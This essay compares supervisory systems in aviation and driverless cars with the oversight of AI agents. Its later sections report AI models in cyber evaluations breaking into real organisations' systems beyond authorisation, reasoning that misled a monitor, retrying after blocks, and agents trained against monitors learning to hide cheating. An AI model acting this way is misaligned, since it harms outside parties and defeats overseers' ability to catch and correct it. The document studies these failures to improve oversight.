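Germany's accident investigation bureau found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had manoeuvred against the advisory from their collision-avoidance system. It also criticised how aviation authorities had introduced the system, because the rules on what pilots should do if a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory were incomplete and partly contradictory. ICAO's later rule that pilots should follow the advisory establishes which instruction takes priority, but it doesn't tell the controller what the advisory is.

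Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in similar circumstances. One crew followed the controller and the other followed the advisory, so both aircraft descended.

### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators select cases that ended badly, so they don't write reports about the nights when a pilot accepted visual separation, watched the right airplane and passed safely behind it. Without a count of those nights, readers can't tell from an accident report how often visual separation fails, or whether another arrangement would fail less often. In the Washington radar tracks, about half of the helicopter flights in the sample had flown above 200 feet and returned safely, though doing so looks like a glaring error in an account of the accident flight alone.

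Hindsight also makes the important signal easier to pick out. A reader of the Washington report knows which alert came before a collision, but the controller had been hearing the same tone all evening. A fair test of the overseers would consider the 2013 near miss and the United flight's close call, which now look like obvious warnings, alongside all the other warnings they received that year that led to nothing.

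Some findings are about what might have happened under different arrangements. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter "might" have received a better warning if a second controller had been handling helicopters. That is reasonable, but some controllers at the tower told investigators that they had better awareness with the jobs combined, because they didn't need to coordinate with a colleague. One accident can't settle that disagreement. Investigators also couldn't ask the helicopter instructor what he saw, because he had died, so they inferred his thinking from his recorded words, his silences and the habits of other pilots.

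Investigators who agree on the facts can still divide the responsibility differently. The NTSB's five members split three to two over the cause of the TWA crash. They had the same recordings and charts but disagreed about how much of the duty to avoid the mountain had belonged to the controller.

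## Supervisory systems in service on aircraft and driverless cars

Service records can show how often a supervisory system intervenes and whether people follow its instructions because, unlike accident reports, they include many flights that ended safely. The fullest records are of resolution advisories, because an aircraft's transponder reports each one to radar stations on the ground.

### How often pilots follow resolution advisories

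Most pilots rarely get a resolution advisory. *TCAS RA not Followed*, a 2017 study by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, cites one per 6,500 flight hours at a large short-haul airline and one per 5,500 in data from IATA, the airlines' trade association.

Earlier estimates of how often pilots failed to follow an advisory ranged from 1% to 35%. The lowest came from an IATA keyword search, which could miss events described without the keywords. The highest included every incorrect response, such as climbing or descending at the wrong rate. To get a better figure, EUROCONTROL surveyed 3,800 pilots. About 36% had received an advisory within five years, and about 15% of those said they had not followed one. EUROCONTROL concluded that pilots probably don't follow around 11% of advisories.

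In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection and serviceability*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) measured pilots' responses to advisories using 12 months of radar recordings. The recordings covered over nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. Aircraft received 1,256 initial advisories, about one per 7,200 flight hours, and 1,176 of these lasted at least eight seconds.

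They judged the responses in two ways. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with a published threshold. But a pilot is allowed five seconds to react, and at the expected acceleration a level aircraft takes another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who responds exactly as the manual assumes has therefore still not reached the required rate after eight seconds. The second method allows for this delay.

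| Response | Strict, after 8 s | Strict, after 12 s | With allowance, after 8 s | With allowance, after 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | (not separate) | (not separate) | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The 34% in the "opposite" row is high mostly because of how responses were counted. About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, often issued while the aircraft was climbing or descending fast. A crew still slowing its climb after eight seconds counted as going the wrong way.

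The shortfall in the "followed" row is harder to dismiss. Advisories to climb or descend had the worst results. At most about a third of crews responded to them correctly under either method.

The survey and the radar study may not contradict each other. With the allowance for reaction time, about 10% of crews in the radar study did not respond or went the opposite way, close to the survey's 11%. The surveyed pilots probably reported the advisories they had decided to ignore, but not the ones they had followed too gently. Neither study tested this explanation.

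Responding weakly to a descend advisory seems to reduce separation. Among aircraft that passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other, crews who followed the advisory cleared the other aircraft by 407 feet on average, compared with 295 feet for crews who responded weakly and 60 feet for crews who did the opposite. These averages come from only four, 12 and two cases respectively, so the order is more believable than the distances.

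Some crews had no advisory to follow. Michalski and Drozdowski found that 1.4% of 122,068 airline flights over 14 days had a collision-avoidance system that was out of service, switched off or missing. Another 0.6% flew for at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet in a mode that shows traffic but gives no advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The mistake is easy to overlook because the traffic display still works.

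### When the pilot has the traffic in sight

In over 70% of the cases in the 2017 survey where a pilot ignored an advisory without a valid reason, the pilot did so after seeing what appeared to be the other aircraft. These pilots thought they had better information than the system.

ICAO wants crews to follow every collision-avoidance advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The FAA also makes an exception for crews that have definitely seen the aircraft causing the advisory. An FAA official told the National Business Aviation Association that US crews complied with about 65 to 70% of advisories that required a manoeuvre (NBAA, 2012). The FAA's data did not include the reasons crews didn't follow the rest.

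In an online discussion, *Crew ignored TCAS RA*, pilots quote guidance that the aircraft in sight may not be the one causing the advisory. The other crew may also be following a coordinated advisory of its own. A pilot looking out of the window can see where an aircraft is, but not what its crew is about to do. In one incident that EUROCONTROL describes, a crew ignored an instruction to descend because the other aircraft was below them and climbing, and they thought descending toward it would increase the risk.

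A refusal can also endanger a third aircraft. EUROCONTROL (2002) reported a case in which a Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 were both at about 7,000 feet. The controller told the 737 to descend, and its crew kept descending despite an advisory to climb. The ATR's crew followed their advisory to descend and went low enough to create a conflict with a third aircraft at 5,000 feet. If both crews had obeyed their advisories, each would have needed to move only 300 feet.

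Sightings can't explain every poor response, though. Pilots are more likely to see each other at low altitude, where aircraft fly more slowly. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the safety website SKYbrary, reports that about 46% of the ignored advisories occurred below 3,000 feet. But above about 29,000 feet, under the strict method, crews correctly followed only four of 28 climb advisories and seven of 40 descend advisories. Most of the others responded too weakly. Better training or an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre might help those crews more than another warning about mistaken sightings.

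A pilot's eyesight is a last defence against collision, and in EUROCONTROL's review of 90 serious losses of separation in cruise, a late visual manoeuvre prevented a collision once. Controllers resolved 49 of the incidents. In 37 others, either the pilots responded to an advisory or the aircraft never came close enough to need one. Luck prevented a collision in the remaining three.

The designers have since made the system less dependent on crews following its advisories. In an older version, two aircraft could keep descending together if one crew ignored its advisory, much as happened at Überlingen. The current version monitors how both aircraft respond and can reverse one crew's advisory if the other crew is not complying, provided that at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four seconds remain before the closest approach. The designers also replaced the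 spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed" with "level off". The old wording had led some pilots to climb or descend faster.

Some aircraft can now fly the advisory automatically. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents this as one remedy for poor compliance. EUROCONTROL identified it as the only cockpit measure that could limit the consequences of an incorrect response. The pilots remain responsible for the aircraft but no longer have to move the controls correctly within a few seconds.

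### Alerts on the controller's screen

The study that the NTSB cited after the Washington collision found that most conflict alerts on controllers' screens need no action. But turning alerts off creates a different danger. In 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 descended into a hill while approaching Guam at night, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The FAA had software there to warn controllers about aircraft flying too low, but it had blocked the warnings across almost the whole area around the airport because so many were false. The NTSB cited this as a contributing factor.

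Wan and colleagues' inequality describes the choice the FAA faced. With the same radar data and terrain map, engineers can reduce false alarms only so far before the software starts to miss real dangers. Blocking the area removed both the false alarms and the real warnings.

### Waiting for the last safe moment

Fighter pilots often dive toward the ground on purpose, for example to fire at a target. A jet whose pilot has fainted in a hard turn may follow the same path. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has no information about the pilot's intentions, so for most of the dive it can't distinguish the two cases.

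The system deals with this by waiting until the pilot's intentions hardly matter. According to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin, the software uses GPS and a stored terrain map and starts a recovery at the last instant. It continually predicts where a recovery would take the aircraft. When the predicted path comes too close to the terrain, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5g. By then, almost any pilot who meant to pull out would already have done so.

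A rough calculation shows how much the right moment varies. At 200 metres a second, with a net upward acceleration of about 4g, the aircraft follows an arc with a radius of 200²/39, or about 1,000 metres. Pulling out of a dive at angle θ then takes about

1,000 × (1 − cos θ) metres of height.

An aircraft loses about 130 metres of height pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 500 metres pulling out of a 60-degree one. In the steeper dive, it loses another 173 metres for every second it spends rolling upright. A fixed minimum height that was safe for the steep dive would interrupt many harmless shallow dives.

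The engineers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing a collision third. This order makes sense because a system that made the aircraft dangerous to fly would be worse than none, and pilots would probably switch off one that kept disrupting their attacks. The pilot can also override a recovery.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests on an F-16. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and the first save came within four months. The magazine described it as a recovery from a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

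Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports the highest published count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is older. Neither source gives the flight hours, the number of unnecessary recoveries or the number of crashes the system failed to prevent, so the counts can't be turned into a success rate. AFRL also says that three-quarters of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The 98% figure is what AFRL expects, rather than a result from service.

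The software can't avoid other aircraft, or a new mast that is missing from its map. An error in its position or in the terrain data could make it pull up too late. And if the aircraft is flying too slowly to pull up sharply, waiting until the last moment may leave it unable to avoid the ground.

### A driverless car asks a person

In remote assistance for driverless cars, the operator decides when to consult the overseer, which reverses the usual arrangement. The car drives itself, and when it meets something it can't interpret, it sends a question to a person who can see the scene through its cameras. The person may reply with an approval or a clarification, according to a report from Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven US companies about the practice in 2026.

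Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, told the senator that its assistants advise a car only when it requests help and do not steer or drive it, The Verge reported. The one exception, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), is a US-based team that responds to crashes and safety incidents and can move a stopped vehicle. The other assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

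Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for about 43 vehicles. The fleet was driving over four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an assistant was on duty.

Waymo's staffing figures show that nobody watches each car continuously. They don't show how busy the assistants are, which depends on how often the cars send questions. If every car were on the road and sent one question an hour, each assistant would have about 84 seconds per question. Nobody could judge the safeguard without also knowing the number of questions, the time taken to answer them and the share of wrong answers.

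A remote assistant plays little part in an emergency that develops in a second or two. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quoted the company as saying that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6. The child had minor injuries. A remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

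### The school buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. By late November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, according to an email from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, in Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. The count was 23 by late January.

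Waymo blamed a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then continue, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo updated the software on 17 November and filed a recall in December.

The incident of 12 January 2026 involved a different kind of mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes it step by step:

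1. A bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.
3. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed.
4. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed.

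Nobody was hurt. The car acted correctly until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant said no or what the camera pictures showed. Its preliminary report also doesn't state how many of the other incidents involved an assistant, so we can't tell from this case how often remote answers are wrong.

It does show a weakness in how the car used the answer. The car stopped because it was uncertain, and a single "no" was then enough to release it. In Wan and colleagues' terms, a report from an unchecked source can safely rule actions out but should not by itself permit them. Waymo could keep the car stopped after a "yes" but require more than a "no", such as a second assistant's answer, before letting it go. Some cars would then block traffic behind a parked bus with its lights off, which is a nuisance but much less serious than hitting a child.

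A software update aimed at the car's own driving would not necessarily prevent this mistake. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, from the agency's filing, that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. The published filing does not include the total. The agency has not concluded that the fix failed, and the period after the update may have been longer or involved more driving.

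Waymo argues that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quoted Waymo's safety chief as saying that the cars handle thousands of bus encounters a week, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing over 10,000 violations a year. Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, so human drivers are a poor standard. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for both groups in the same city.

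### When each system acts and who answers for it

| System | When it acts | What it uses | What it may miss | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution advisory | Seconds before a possible collision | Transponder signals from nearby aircraft | Aircraft without a working transponder | The pilots, who must normally follow it |
| Controller's alert | When software predicts or detects a conflict, or an aircraft is too low | Radar tracks and, for terrain, a map | Whether the pilots already see the danger | The controller, and the government as employer |
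| Auto GCAS | At the last moment for a safe recovery | GPS, a terrain map and the aircraft's motion | The pilot's intentions; obstacles not on the map | The pilot keeps command, but may be unconscious |
| Remote assistance | When the car asks | The car's question and camera views | Anything the cameras don't show clearly | Mainly the company |

Auto GCAS copes best with not knowing what the operator intends, because it can delay its decision until the intention no longer matters. This works only when the software can reliably predict the danger and has a recovery ready. An alert to an air traffic controller has to come earlier, because the controller must understand it and speak to a pilot, who then has to act. Many of the conflicts flagged that early would have resolved without intervention.

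When a car has stopped, its remote assistant has more time and could look again or ask a colleague. The main risk is that the car treats a hurried answer as certain. The company decides how the car uses the assistant's answers, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act does.

### What Cruise left out

A regulator can hold a company to account only for what the regulator finds out. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

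California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The department said Cruise had shown its officials video of the first impact but not the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the video for regulators, in some meetings over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

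The overseer in this case depended on the operator for the video, the written account and the explanation. Investigators in Austin depended less on the operator because the school buses had their own cameras.

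## AI agents supervised from a partial view

An AI agent supplies much of the evidence people use to judge its work, as Cruise did for its regulators. If an employee asks an agent to move a colleague's flight, the agent may read a dozen emails and web pages and send several requests to the airline's booking system. It may then write two sentences about the result, which may be all the employee reads.

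### What the overseer sees

| What the overseer gets | What it shows | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Request for approval | The next action | Earlier steps, and effects on other systems |
| Summary | The result, in the agent's words | The files it read and the step that decided the outcome |
| Log | Commands, replies and times | Who authorised the action, and what it means for other people |
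| Final output | The finished file or booking | Messages sent and records changed along the way |

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that the agent that acted may also write the explanation and run the checks meant to justify its action. A person who relies on all three therefore has the agent as their only source.

The agent's view is partial too. It can read every email about a flight without knowing whether an employee has the right to change a colleague's booking. An agent working in a web browser can read "submit" on a button without knowing that pressing it starts a formal process. The agent usually knows more than the person overseeing it about what it has done, but often knows less about what it was allowed to do.

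Closer monitoring solves only part of the problem. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a researcher. Approving every reply would save her little work, but if she only reviews the overall pattern once a week, she may learn of a breach of confidence long after it happened. They suggest that she set rules beforehand, including conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, and revise them after inspecting the results. Their argument is philosophical and they didn't test it. The proposal also depends on the agent recognising when one of those conditions applies.

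### Judges who have not read the text

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of supervision in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by asking human judges to answer questions about a story they couldn't read. In "consultancy", one expert who had read the story argued for an answer, which could be right or wrong. In "debate", two experts who had read it argued for opposing answers. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

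Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human experts with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. Language-model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time, respectively.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on more kinds of task. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Debate also beat the judge's unaided answers when only the debaters could see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

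Debate helped because an opponent who has read the same story can point out what the first expert left out, and that should still apply even though the models tested are now old. An agent at work rarely has such an opponent, so its overseer is closer to the judge in a consultancy, who hears from only one expert. Unlike much of an agent's work, the test questions had known answers, and a wrong choice harmed nobody.

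Another way to inform the judge is to show it the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A weaker model monitoring a coding agent caught far more cheating when it read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and output. But when the researchers trained the agent too hard against reasoning that the monitor flagged, the agent learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

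### How people approve and interrupt agents

Some of the best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

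Experienced users may be watching the agent and stepping in instead of approving actions in advance. That can work if the agent changes a file that is easy to restore, but not if it has already sent an email. The rates don't show whether people interrupted the right actions. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so much of the supervision depended on the agent's judgment of when to ask.

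Someone choosing an agent would want to know at which points it stops for approval. Shi and DiFranzo looked for this information in 63 public documents about agent software. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| Feature | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
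| Monitoring or logs | 37 | 23 |
| A stop before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair harm | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

Many documents mentioned human review without specifying when it took place. This matters because a reviewer who is asked to approve a payment after it has been made can't prevent it. A checker counted as independent only if it was separate from the agent or used meaningfully different evidence, so a second call to the same model did not automatically qualify.

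The study covers only what outsiders can find out, so it may miss safeguards that a product's documents don't mention. One person did the main coding, without an independent second coder. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. They collected no data from users, so their counts can't establish how often people approve or interrupt an agent, or whether either action prevents harm.

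### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, several companies began to discover that AI models under test had attacked real organisations. Developers test a model's hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. These exercises are supposed to run on an isolated network.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases from exercises built by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful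 software that ran on 15 outside systems.

Each party knew something that the others didn't.

| Party | What it knew | What it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the developer | What it had told the models, and that it had switched off their usual safeguards against hacking | That the internet was open |
| Irregular, the contractor | How it had designed the exercises | That the internet was open, and that one fictional company shared its name with a real website |
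| The models | What the systems they reached sent back, including signs that they were real | Whether anyone had authorised an attack on those systems |

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

The models had the most direct evidence that the isolation had failed, but they responded to it differently. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the target was real but carried on. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company was reachable and had the right name. Mythos 5 noticed signs of the real internet, then talked itself back into believing that everything was simulated. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic later re-ran that model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack, so it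 may have stopped the first time by chance.

Other developers had used the same contractor. CyberScoop reported that Irregular's tests also involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the AI Incident Database lists a similar case with a Meta model. Irregular says all these disclosures concern the same underlying issue.

Two other incidents that summer had different causes. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that really was isolated and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Record reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real targets after the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave it internet access. Better isolation checks would have addressed the Irregular cases, but the institute's test needed enforceable limits on what the model could do online.

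### Who had to keep the tests isolated

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. Neither Anthropic's July report nor Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* identifies who had agreed to check the network before each run. Most likely, each company relied on the other, or on the original design, to keep the tests isolated. Anthropic listed checks that either company could have made, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs.

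Irregular and Anthropic also describe the models' instructions differently. Irregular wrote that the instructions told the model which addresses inside Irregular's network to use to find the fictional company, and that nothing told the model to go elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that nothing limited where the model could look. Both accounts can be true, since telling a model where a target is doesn't forbid it from looking elsewhere.

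Anthropic came closest to accepting responsibility. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to making them without admitting sole fault. Irregular blamed the clash of names on "human oversight", meaning a mistake, and listed improvements to its own procedures. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, objected that Irregular's post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and offered outsiders no way to verify them.

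Anthropic's position is reasonable, because it decided to run the models without their usual safeguards and could have refused to start until somebody verified the isolation. But Irregular controlled details that Anthropic might not have seen. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in commercial AI. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the task but may never hear about the weaknesses. The paper argues that the regulated user should remain primarily responsible, while the other parties also answer for risks they create, according to their knowledge and control.

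The model can't take the companies' place. Dykstra (2026) notes in *Accountable partial understanding* that an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless people have arranged for it to do so.

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that the exercise can be solved, state which systems are in scope and monitor each run live. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

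### Months between the agent's evidence and the overseer's

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had identified all three by the next day. It notified Irregular and started contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. Opus 4.7 had written during its runs that the target was real, but nobody at Anthropic acted on this until the review.

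The first review, in July, also missed a case. It covered about 141,000 records but overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in September.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 77 working years. Software has to do most of this reading, so oversight depends heavily on what it can detect.

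A real attack is also hard to spot because the exercises themselves call for attacks. Irregular reported that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's standard safeguards against hacking would have stopped all three July incidents, but they would also have stopped the exercises almost immediately, because the instructions themselves trigger them. A monitor needs information about which systems are in scope to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

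### When the agent's reasons persuade the monitor

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, mainly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that view in September, saying it shouldn't have relied on the models' words alone to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

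Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system when it saw that evidence in isolation, but it rarely did so during its task. In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each reply that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier steps. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled its evidence as real at about 1% of its steps.

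Anthropic also tested whether two of its monitors would have caught the three July incidents. One, called "auto mode", checks an agent's proposed action before it runs and can block it. The other reads the record afterwards, including the agent's reasoning.

| Model | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Monitor reading the record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, too few to catch the incident |
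| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught the incident, probably only because the model had written about the harm |

In the Mythos 5 case, the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated led the monitor to classify the model's actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and replies, the monitor flagged about half the actions. In the research model's case, by contrast, the commands and replies gave little sign of harm, but the model's own words alerted the monitor.

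Baker and colleagues found that reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor, but these cases show that it can also mislead one. An overseer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and act if either run raises an alarm. That would have caught both cases, but it would also produce more false alarms.

Blocking an action doesn't end the risk. In a limited set of re-runs, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which auto mode usually blocked too. Wan and colleagues warned about this kind of retrying, and a monitor that ends the task gives the agent fewer chances to retry.

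### Giving the agent a duty to report hazards

If the agent is the first to see a hazard, an obvious remedy is to require it to report it. Anthropic's new practices do this on a small scale. Before an evaluation, testers should ask the model to try to escape from the test environment, under close human supervision, and to "stop and report" if it succeeds. Baum and colleagues' conditions for stopping would extend the idea to everyday work.

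A report can reach the overseer before the harm occurs, and it can contain something no outside monitor would detect, as the research model's record did. If Opus 4.7 had stopped to report that the target appeared to be a real company, a person could have checked within minutes. As in Tong's warehouse, the reports must be selective enough for the overseer to take them seriously.

The agent also needs a way to stop its task and someone to receive its report. According to Anthropic's summary of the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. An exercise that can't be solved as intended and rewards only finding the hidden information pushes a model toward the actions it should report.

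Even with a working channel, an overseer has several reasons not to rely on the agent's reports alone. An agent can report only hazards it recognises, and Mythos 5 mostly explained the evidence away. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so a rule against lying might not have helped.

The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. When it paused the record at various points and asked whether the actions were causing real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when Anthropic promised that the answer was a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic considers this effect modest, but a reporting system depends on the agent being at least as open with its overseers as it is in private.

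Instructions can also become less effective over time. Anthropic re-ran the Mythos 5 incident from points near the harmful actions and added a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task.

| Model's turns since the reminder | Re-runs in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A duty to report that is stated only at the start of a 30-hour task may therefore have little effect by the end. These re-runs began midway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the figures may not apply to ordinary work.

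Giving the model a clear fact from outside worked better. When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with its original plan, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Network equipment can detect an outside connection without relying on the agent's report, so in this case the overseer could have had better information than the operator and passed it on.

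The independent check should therefore use evidence that the agent doesn't write, such as network records or the state of the booking system. As with Wan and colleagues' planner, the agent's report can justify stopping but can't replace the check. Anthropic's new monitor for its own evaluations follows this pattern. When it detects an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, whether or not the model has reported anything.

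Newer models may report more reliably, but the evidence so far is mixed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, which makes it hard to predict what they would do on a real network.

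Anthropic's findings also need an independent check, because the company investigated its own models and relied heavily on other models to grade the results. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the records and interview its staff. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended.
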